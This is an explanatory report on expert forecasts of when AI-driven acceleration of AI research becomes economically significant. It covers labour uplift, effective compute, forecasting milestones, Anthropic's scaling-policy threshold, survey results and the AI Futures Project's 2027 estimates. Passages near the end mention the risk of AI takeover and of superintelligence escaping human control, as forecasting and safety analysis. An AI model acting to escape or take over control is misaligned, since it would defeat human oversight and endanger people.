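# When AI's speed-up of AI research becomes economically significant: what experts disagree about and how to weigh it

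## What is being forecast: faster coding, faster AI progress and a changed economy

AI research and development (AI R&D) means thinking up new methods, writing code, running experiments, gathering data and training models to make AI systems more capable. AI systems now do part of this work. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude writes much of the code while engineers direct and review it. Better AI can therefore speed up the research that leads to better AI. Experts disagree about how large this effect is, whether each speed-up will lead to further ones, and how soon the effect will matter to the wider economy, with estimates ranging from months to decades.

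The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that this explosion may not happen if new ideas become harder to find or some other input becomes scarce.

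People disagree partly about facts and partly because they are forecasting different events. A tool that makes a programmer eight times as fast may barely speed up a company's research, and doubling the speed of research may leave national output unchanged.

### From one task to the whole economy

Suppose a researcher at an AI company wants to test a new way of training a model. Writing the code takes her eight hours. The test then occupies the company's chips for three days, and she spends another eight hours studying the results and choosing what to try next. If an AI tool writes the code under her direction in one hour, the coding goes eight times as fast.

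Her own work on the experiment falls only from sixteen hours to nine, because the tool doesn't shorten the hours of study. If she fills the freed time with more experiments, she gets as much done as if she worked about 1.8 times as fast without AI. This figure is the labour uplift, which is how many times faster human researchers would have to work without AI to match what they now achieve with it.

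Discoveries grow more slowly than research labour, because every idea needs a test and the company has no more chips than before. Economists measure this effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. If labour and experiment compute (the computation used to test ideas) matter equally, each has an elasticity of one half, and the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. An uplift of 1.8x then makes methods improve about 1.3 times as fast.

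These discoveries raise algorithmic efficiency, which means it takes less computation to train a model to a given level. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Most of the estimates they collect for the yearly gain are between 3x and 10x.

A model's capability depends on its effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. Suppose each normally triples in a year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. If algorithmic efficiency improves 1.3 times as fast and training compute grows at its usual rate, effective compute grows about thirteenfold. Because this growth compounds, that equals about fourteen months of ordinary progress in twelve. The 8x speed-up at the task therefore speeds up AI progress by a little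 under 1.2x.

The example is invented, but Anthropic has published a figure of the same size for the first link. In *When AI builds itself*, the company reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

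In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked in the opposite direction and asked what it would take for AI to double the overall pace of progress. Methods would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She used a range of 2x to 3x to allow for uncertainty, and squared it to get a labour uplift of 4x to 9x. She then raised her guess to about 10x for the present, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. These are rough numbers from a very simple model, but they explain why Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call a 1.7x pace of progress a much bigger deal than employees who are 1.7 times as productive. On the assumptions of the example above, a 1.7x overall pace would take a labour uplift of almost 6x.

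A speed-up may not always shrink by this much. The losses come from the steps that the tool doesn't speed up, and an AI that also chose better experiments would make both the researcher's time and the company's chips more productive. The chain is also a loop, because the improved model becomes the next coding tool. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of such a loop by multiplying the elasticities along it, so a low elasticity at any step weakens the whole loop.

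Suppose an AI company sells the improved model to an accounting firm, which uses it for bookkeeping. The AI company's revenue rises the month the firm subscribes. But national output rises only if the firm serves more clients or the bookkeepers it no longer needs produce something elsewhere, and either may take years.

The model might also have improved mainly at skills an accountant doesn't use. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. Progress could be much faster where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding, than in work where judging the result is slow or expensive. AI research could then accelerate without an increase in economic growth.

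### Two measures of capability

Most forecasts of AI progress are based on one of two measures. The first is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

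AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The number describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model runs. A model that fails half the time at tasks that take a person an afternoon cannot simply replace that person for the afternoon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Estimating labour uplift from a horizon would also require knowing how long people spend giving instructions, waiting and checking the output.

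The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, set the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A score means nothing by itself, but a steeper rise over time means faster progress. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so a linear rise in the index can accompany exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can do.

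Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that the two differ because Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks (in which a model acts over many steps), while progress in mathematics does more to move Epoch's at the top end. If so, models that improved mainly at coding would show a sharper acceleration on Anthropic's internal index than on Epoch's public one.

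### The milestones

Forecasters attach dates to at least six different events along this chain.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| 2x pace of progress | AI capabilities improve as much in one year as they used to in two | Model capability |
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | The single task |
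| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Research labour |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress keeps speeding up even if human staff and compute stop growing | The loop from models back to research |
| Visible effect on company revenue | AI companies' sales grow clearly faster because research has sped up | Company income |
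| Visible effect on GDP | National output grows clearly faster than its earlier trend because of AI | The whole economy |

A doubled pace is the nearest of these, and Anthropic had roughly reached it by October 2026, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The pace could double once and then hold steady, so doubling does not imply self-sustaining acceleration. Acceleration sustains itself only if each gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of further gains more than proportionally. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for a more extreme case, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

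The terms Automated Coder and SAR come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland and colleagues belong. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines both exactly. An Automated Coder, running on 5 per cent of a company's compute, matches the output of all its human coders working without AI. This compares AI alone with people alone, so a company could pass this point and its engineers could still be worth their salaries. A SAR must do the same and also have the "research taste" of a team in which everyone is as good as the best human researcher. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, the part of the job that the coding tool in the example did not affect.

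The Project also tracks a broader milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, such a system could automate 95 per cent of the remote-work jobs in the United States. The milestone concerns what AI is able to do, whether or not it is used that way. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish ability from use in research, where slow adoption or regulation could keep people at work long after AI could do the job at equal cost.

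The two economic milestones have no agreed thresholds. Forecasters rarely say how much faster revenue or GDP would have to grow, or for how long, before they would consider either milestone reached.

People nevertheless often compare forecasts of these events as if they were forecasts of one thing, often under the label "AI timelines" or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything). This can lead to errors of decades. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by the AI Futures Project, gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six possible endpoints for a "timeline", from the development of a system with particular abilities, through a visible impact on the physical world, to human extinction.

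New evidence can also change a person's forecast for one milestone much more than for another. METR's assessment moved Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives one of the more careful definitions. The version in force since 8 July 2026 sets a threshold for automated AI R&D that Anthropic's models can cross in either of two ways.

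One route is replacement, which requires that the models could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. The new rate must be twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed significantly to the research. It must also be plausible that the doubling is due in large part to automated research rather than more staff or compute, so that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

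The policy explains what "twice" means with an example. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress means roughly 81-fold growth in a year, because two ordinary years would give nine times nine. Anthropic adds that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, since doubling the inputs need not double the rate of progress.

The definition specifies the size of the change and the baseline exactly, but the cause need only be "plausible". It also names no single measure of aggregate capabilities, so whether the threshold has been met could depend on the choice between effective compute, the ECI and the AECI. This leaves room for judgement. In early November 2026 Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The same week, Cotra concluded from METR's report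 that Anthropic had already crossed it.

Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any risk report on the model from which it withholds information that matters to the overall assessment.

### Three senses of "economically significant"

Faster AI research can matter economically by changing how well AI companies perform, by speeding up AI progress enough to alter investment and policy, or by changing economy-wide growth.

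Even a small speed-up can matter to an AI company. A firm that releases its next model two months early may win customers from its rivals and can spend the extra revenue on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that such effects are already happening, and point out that the resulting loop could accelerate AI capabilities without substantially affecting GDP.

Investors and governments may respond to the pace of AI capabilities well before economic output changes. A government that expects two years of progress in the next twelve months has reason to introduce AI rules sooner, and an electricity company has reason to reconsider what it builds. Anthropic's threshold also concerns the pace of capabilities. The company ties safety measures to it because faster AI research could make other dangers develop very quickly, regardless of economic growth.

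Economy-wide growth is much harder to shift, partly because the economy is so large. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the frontier AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing about fourfold annually. Another year at that rate would add sales worth less than 0.1% of world output, which is a little over $100 trillion. Sales are an imperfect guide to economic effect, as customers may gain far more than they pay. The Project calculates that if fourfold growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. It gives this extrapolation only some weight, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

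National growth could also pick up without any speed-up in AI research, if enough businesses learned to make good use of the models they already have.

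## What surveys and panels of experts have said

Few surveys have included a direct question about how much AI will speed up AI progress, and the one with the most precise question had eighteen participants. Researchers have asked larger panels about coding scores, hiring and other things that might change as AI progress speeds up. Interviews give more of the experts' reasoning but no probabilities.

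### A tripled pace before 2029

In August 2025 METR reported on a pilot study it had run with the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and studies forecasts. The participants were eight experts, who had done technical AI research or had experience forecasting AI, and ten superforecasters, who had excellent records in general forecasting contests but were not AI specialists.

Each participant estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be three times the pace. The median expert gave 20 per cent and the median superforecaster 8 per cent.

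The question doesn't specify a cause, so a surge in spending on chips could also cause the event. Neither group thought such a surge likely. Both expected the sharpest acceleration in post-training, which refines a model after its main training run. Nobody can simply look up effective compute, and it is hard to compare across very different models, so the study used a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value.

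METR then asked for the same probability, assuming that AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose from 8 to 18 per cent, and the experts' from 20 to 20.5. METR concluded that finding out whether AI can do such projects would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups, but nearly all of the change came from the superforecasters.

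If someone answered 8 and then 18, and thought the pace could not triple without such systems, they must have put the chance of getting the systems at about 44 per cent (8 divided by 18). Someone who answered 20 both times either expected the systems anyway or doubted that they would make much difference. Medians don't show whether individuals moved in opposite directions, so this is only a rough guide to what the groups were thinking.

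The experts raised their forecasts when given the stronger assumption that a panel of experts had agreed AI could replace human researchers. They then considered a tripled pace more likely than not, whereas some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. High scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, changed neither group's forecast much. Many participants already expected AI to beat people on it by 2027. One participant wrote that novelty and open-ended planning probably matter a great deal for speeding up research, and that the benchmark didn't seem to measure them.

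The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about what would follow. Participants gave probabilities for four extreme events, including a doubling of world energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. For each event, the experts' median was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Both groups gave higher probabilities when assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts generally took a tripled pace to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on that, and they expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent such extreme events.

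With so few participants, one or two people could shift a median noticeably. Answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude, and METR saw signs that some participants understood the terms differently. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and METR warns that the group doesn't represent AI experts in general.

Others have nevertheless relied on the pilot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large international group of scientists, concludes that experts disagree about whether automated research could dramatically accelerate AI progress in the coming decade, and cites the pilot's probabilities. The 18 per cent the report gives for the month-long scenario matches the superforecasters' median. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed the pilot's range of 8 to 20 per cent among the best evidence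 for acceleration. The range is at least as good evidence of doubt, since even the median expert gave a tripled pace only a 20 per cent chance.

A much larger group gave a similar figure for a more extreme event, but the question was odd. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, known as LEAP, of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make monthly forecasts. LEAP also includes about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. One of its 2025 questions described a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030, in which AI does years of research in days and weeks. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the experts' figure as 23 per cent.

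Respondents estimated what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, so the figure isn't quite a probability. Someone who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25 per cent for the rapid scenario.

### Forecasts of proxies

LEAP's fourth wave, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, was about AI research. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, its questions were meant to bring out forecasts about whether AI-driven improvements in AI could lead to an explosion of capabilities. Participants forecast measurable proxies that such an explosion would probably affect: scores on a coding benchmark, junior hiring at technology companies, company value per employee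 and the capacity of large data centres.

The coding question used the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of difficult programming tasks. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure of 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

The experts did underestimate progress, but the measure was coarse. According to a comment on the results, the set contained only fifteen problems, and the leading models had each solved one when the survey began. The expert forecast therefore amounted to about two problems in 2026 and five by 2030, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had together solved three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved only two that no model had solved before.

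Opinions on the same question also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 per cent by 2030, almost twice the median expert's figure. Across the panel's earlier questions, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

The other proxies are harder to interpret, because people gave similar answers for different reasons. The median expert expected people with at most a year's experience to remain about 7 per cent of new hires at the top fifteen technology companies through 2040. One forecaster thought companies would use AI tools and contractors instead of beginners, while others blamed the wider economy. The median expert also expected leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from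 $14.2 million. Some participants attributed high valuations to a bubble, and others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring. Even an accurate forecast of either number would therefore be weak evidence about the pace of AI research.

The panel forecast AI capabilities again in its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its forecasts for METR's time horizon at a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. The median expert expected this horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and to reach eight hours by 2030. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2028.

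The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth that participants expected by December had already happened. Reaching eight hours would take less than one and a half more doublings, and the median expert had forecast it for 2030.

The same participants expected AGI much later. The question defined it as an affordable commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system existed. Assuming they would, the experts' median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters'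 median was 2047. They had been more doubtful than the experts in the pilot, but now gave slightly earlier dates than the experts for both the time horizon and AGI.

Most participants changed their views only slightly over nine months of new model releases. In both the first and eighth waves, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose by 0.2 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15 per cent moved up by more than one level and 11 per cent moved down by more than one.

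The Forecasting Research Institute's next two waves dealt with other subjects. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes and cybercrime, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers possible benefits.

### Why researchers disagree

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited. They published the interviews in March 2026 in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven interviewees worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. The interviewers asked how AI would accelerate AI R&D, whether the acceleration might reinforce itself, and whether the researchers expected an intelligence explosion that would eventually continue without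 people.

Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described much the same path, from coding assistants to systems that do research on their own. They disagreed about how hard the later steps would be. Most company researchers thought incremental improvements would be enough, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs.

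One company researcher argued that a model that is very good at coding is already most of the way to doing machine-learning research. The researcher assumed that METR's time horizon would keep doubling every four months and guessed that 40-hour tasks were five doublings away, so models would reach them in spring 2027. A PhD student doubted that current language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will be groundbreaking.

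Fifteen of the interviewees, including optimists and sceptics, made a similar distinction between carrying out experiments and deciding which ones are worth doing. Many expected deciding to be harder for AI. Two said more specifically that models can already generate plenty of ideas but can't reliably pick out the good ones. Limits on computing power came up in eleven interviews and limits on data in five.

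Opinions didn't divide neatly by employer. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. One company researcher objected to the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement and expected gradual change. The PhD student who doubted that AI could have groundbreaking ideas still expected it to find significantly more efficient ways of training models within a year or two.

Interviewees explained the divide in different ways. A researcher with experience at a frontier company said people there had seen earlier objections to rapid progress proved wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said people who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some company researchers said strong believers tend to leave universities for AI companies, so researchers' beliefs may partly explain where they work.

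These explanations are plausible but can't be tested with this sample. Field and colleagues found participants through publications, workshops and personal recommendations, and one person identified the themes in the transcripts. The counts describe 25 people willing to discuss the subject, not AI researchers in general.

Differences in access to information cannot explain all of the disagreement either. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They also show that survey answers can be unstable. The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047, thirteen years earlier than the median from a survey the year before. Different wordings of a question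 about the same milestone can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

### The results by date

Most of these results predate the strongest evidence. Even the panel's eighth wave closed about five months before the period in which METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Lifland and colleagues called that acceleration "very unexpected" and sharply revised their forecasts, so the older medians may not reflect what respondents now believe.

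Two more recent documents show what people in the field want, but neither contains a forecast. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which calls for tools to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories warned that capabilities might outrun human understanding and control, but wrote that the size of the acceleration is hard to predict. On 7 November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A researcher could favour this without expecting a runaway acceleration.

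| When | Who answered | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI researchers, reported by Sarma and colleagues | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |
| August 2025 (published) | 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, METR | Effective compute grows three times as fast as in 2018–2024, for two years before 2029 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8%; if AI beats people on month-long projects, 20.5% and 18% |
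| August–September 2025 | 25 researchers, Field and colleagues | AI recursively improves itself | 2 clearly dismissed it; no probabilities |
| November–December 2025 | LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute | Share of hard coding problems solved | Median 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030; a model reached 33% soon after the survey |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts and superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | Medians 2030 and 2028 |
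| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts and superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Medians 2050 and 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

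## The view that the speed-up is under way and will compound within about two years

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project replaced forecasts that were less than three months old. They all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Before the update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the group's shortest timelines, gave a SAR only even odds of arriving before 2029. The group now puts the chance that TED-AI, which could do all white-collar work, arrives before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

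### Why they expect the speed-up to compound

The argument starts from METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic are improving about twice as fast as before, and its guess that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up from AI alone at 1.7x. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario the Project published in 2025, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

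Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers already get through roughly a year's work in a month. The models behind this speed-up will soon be out of date, and she considers it a reasonable default that researchers will speed up further as models improve. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) within a year.

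A hypothetical example shows how many years of progress could fit into one. Suppose AI progress runs at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again each time AI improves by as much as it once did in a year. The first of these steps takes six months, the second three months and the third six weeks. However many steps follow, the total never reaches twelve months. If the pace stayed at 2x, ten steps would take five years. Real research would hit some limit before the steps became absurdly short, so the forecast depends on how far AI gets before then.

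The speed-up will not necessarily compound. In Cotra's model the easy ideas run out, so labour uplift has to keep growing just to hold the pace at 2x, and has to grow faster still for the pace to rise. People who expect the pace to rise say they have seen no obstacle so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Outsiders can't check METR's observation properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

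### How the AI Futures Project arrives at its dates

Lifland and colleagues used several simple extrapolations and one large simulation.

The team starts from an estimate of today's models' research taste, assumes that this skill will keep improving at the recent rate of AI progress, and calculates when it will be high enough for a SAR. The result is July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs.

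This method assumes no further acceleration, so someone who accepts its inputs can expect a SAR in 2027 without believing in a feedback loop. The weak point is the starting level, since research taste is much harder to measure than coding.

**Labour uplift.** The team extrapolates the growth in AI company staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work. The basic technique comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which used it in August to forecast the Automated Coder milestone. That forecast extrapolated uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help.

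Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the current coding uplift is 2x, that the excess over 1x doubles every five months, and that the uplift at the milestone is 20x. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028.

The date depends heavily on the starting value for coding uplift. In Anthropic's staff surveys, that uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Kokotajlo used a figure lower than 4x, partly because METR had measured only 1.04x to 1.2x in a separate study, though METR believed its figures were too low. Starting from 4x, with the other two numbers unchanged, would bring the date forward to about September 2027. The August update concedes that staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that unless this bias has also grown a lot, the uplift above 1x has still doubled more than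 three times in under a year.

In November the team fitted an exponential curve to self-reported labour uplift and got a SAR in mid-2028, the latest date from any of its methods. It thinks the exponential may understate future growth and the self-reports may overstate the uplift. These errors would partly cancel out, but nobody knows which is larger.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes a chart of how much of the company's AI R&D falls at each of several levels of automation. The headline figure was that Claude leads about a quarter of the work, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Lifland and colleagues extended the trends in the chart and got a SAR in late 2027, again without any further speed-up from automation.

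This assumes that automating enough tasks adds up to automating research. Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts that an intelligence explosion is close, notes that level 5 on the chart is still at zero. Level 5 also seems to mean full autonomy on a task, which is much less than the ability to build a successor. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, and people to keep the essential work in between, which is hard to specify. If he is right, Anthropic could still need its researchers even as the chart approached 100 per cent.

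The team infers that each recent point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has multiplied uplift by more than earlier points did, and assumes this factor will keep growing linearly. If the staff's self-reports are accurate, the projected date for a SAR is December 2027. If AI made no meaningful contribution twelve months ago, uplift must have climbed more steeply since, and the date moves up to July 2027.

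Tom Davidson's simple model assumes a software-only singularity, in which better methods keep accelerating AI progress without more chips. Superintelligence then follows in about a year, from which Lifland and colleagues infer a SAR sometime in 2027. The model shows how fast progress could be if the feedback loop is strong enough, but it provides no evidence that the loop is that strong.

The AI Futures Project's full model simulates the automation of coding, then of research taste, and then the growth towards superintelligence. Each run uses different values for the unknown quantities. In November the team kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7x that month. In half of those runs, a SAR arrived by February 2027.

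This is earlier than the date from the research taste extrapolation because AI already has more research taste in the surviving runs, typically matching a median human researcher by September 2026, and because the simulation lets automation speed up progress further. When the team also required an acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026, the dates moved later, because this requirement implied slower growth since May than in most of the surviving runs.

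Filtering works well if the model is basically right and only its inputs were wrong. But even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a pace this high by November, so the February date comes from runs at the far edge of the model's predictions. If the model missed the acceleration because its structure is wrong, the surviving runs may be a poor guide to what comes next.

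| Method | Main assumption | Date for a SAR | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace continues without speeding up | July or September 2027 | Recent pace of AI progress |
| Labour uplift | Uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff self-reports |
| Task automation | Tasks keep moving up the automation levels at the recent rate | Late 2027 | Anthropic's chart |
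| Uplift per ECI point | Each point adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 | ECI, with self-reports for the later date |
| Davidson's toy model | Better methods alone can sustain acceleration | Sometime in 2027 | None for the main assumption |
| Filtered simulation | The model's structure is right | February 2027; later with the May condition | METR's estimate |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks. The research taste extrapolation is a simplified version of the full simulation, so a mistake in how the team models taste would affect both. The labour uplift method and the December date in the ECI method both use staff self-reports. METR's estimate and the automation chart, which make up much of the remaining evidence, are both about Anthropic.

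The evidence is partly independent, since Anthropic's staff could be wrong about their own productivity even if METR was right about the pace. But METR's report influenced the new forecasts more than anything else did, so a serious error in it would undo much of the update.

### Others who expect it soon

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, previously led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. He gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development doesn't slow, speaking as a private citizen in an interview published on 16 November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He meant systems much better than people at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling.

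Christiano's number is smaller than the AI Futures Project's, but it refers to a more extreme event, and it leaves a two-in-three chance that superintelligence takes longer than a year. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers skip precautions that would slow them down. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

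Kokotajlo goes further than Christiano. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate published on 27 November, he gave a more than 50 per cent chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. He expects superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil, who argued the other side, put the chance of such an explosion before 2029 at about 20 per cent. They agreed that the difference wasn't huge and that either probability would justify serious preparation.

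Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at under 50 per cent, "but not so far under". If nobody slows down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He thinks some people have overreacted by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can shift the dates a lot, so he recommends plans that work whether or not the crucial events happen in 2027.

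A common fallback argument is that even a speed-up that never compounds would bring powerful AI fairly soon. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that if the doubling was a one-time jump, reasonable extrapolations still reach superhuman AI as early as 2028 or 2029. Linch also suggests that models that seem to make researchers many times faster still can't run a medium-sized internet business by themselves because AI research may be more like mathematics, where problems are well defined, than like entrepreneurship. That would make an early SAR more plausible, but a SAR would then be weaker evidence that AI could soon do every other job. The essay takes its 10x uplift from Cotra and cites the AI Futures Project for 2027, so it adds an argument but not a separate forecast.

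### What the companies are aiming for

OpenAI announced in autumn 2025 that it wanted an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It reported reaching that goal in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By that definition, the goal allows a great deal of human help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents produced, and people still chose the research priorities and judged the results. OpenAI published newer figures in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research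 tasks without human help but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the systems that run trained models.

Agents nonetheless do a large amount of work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, though as recently as May agents had done less work than humans. At public prices, the median researcher by agent use was spending more than $600 a day on agents, and the top tenth were spending more than $7,000.

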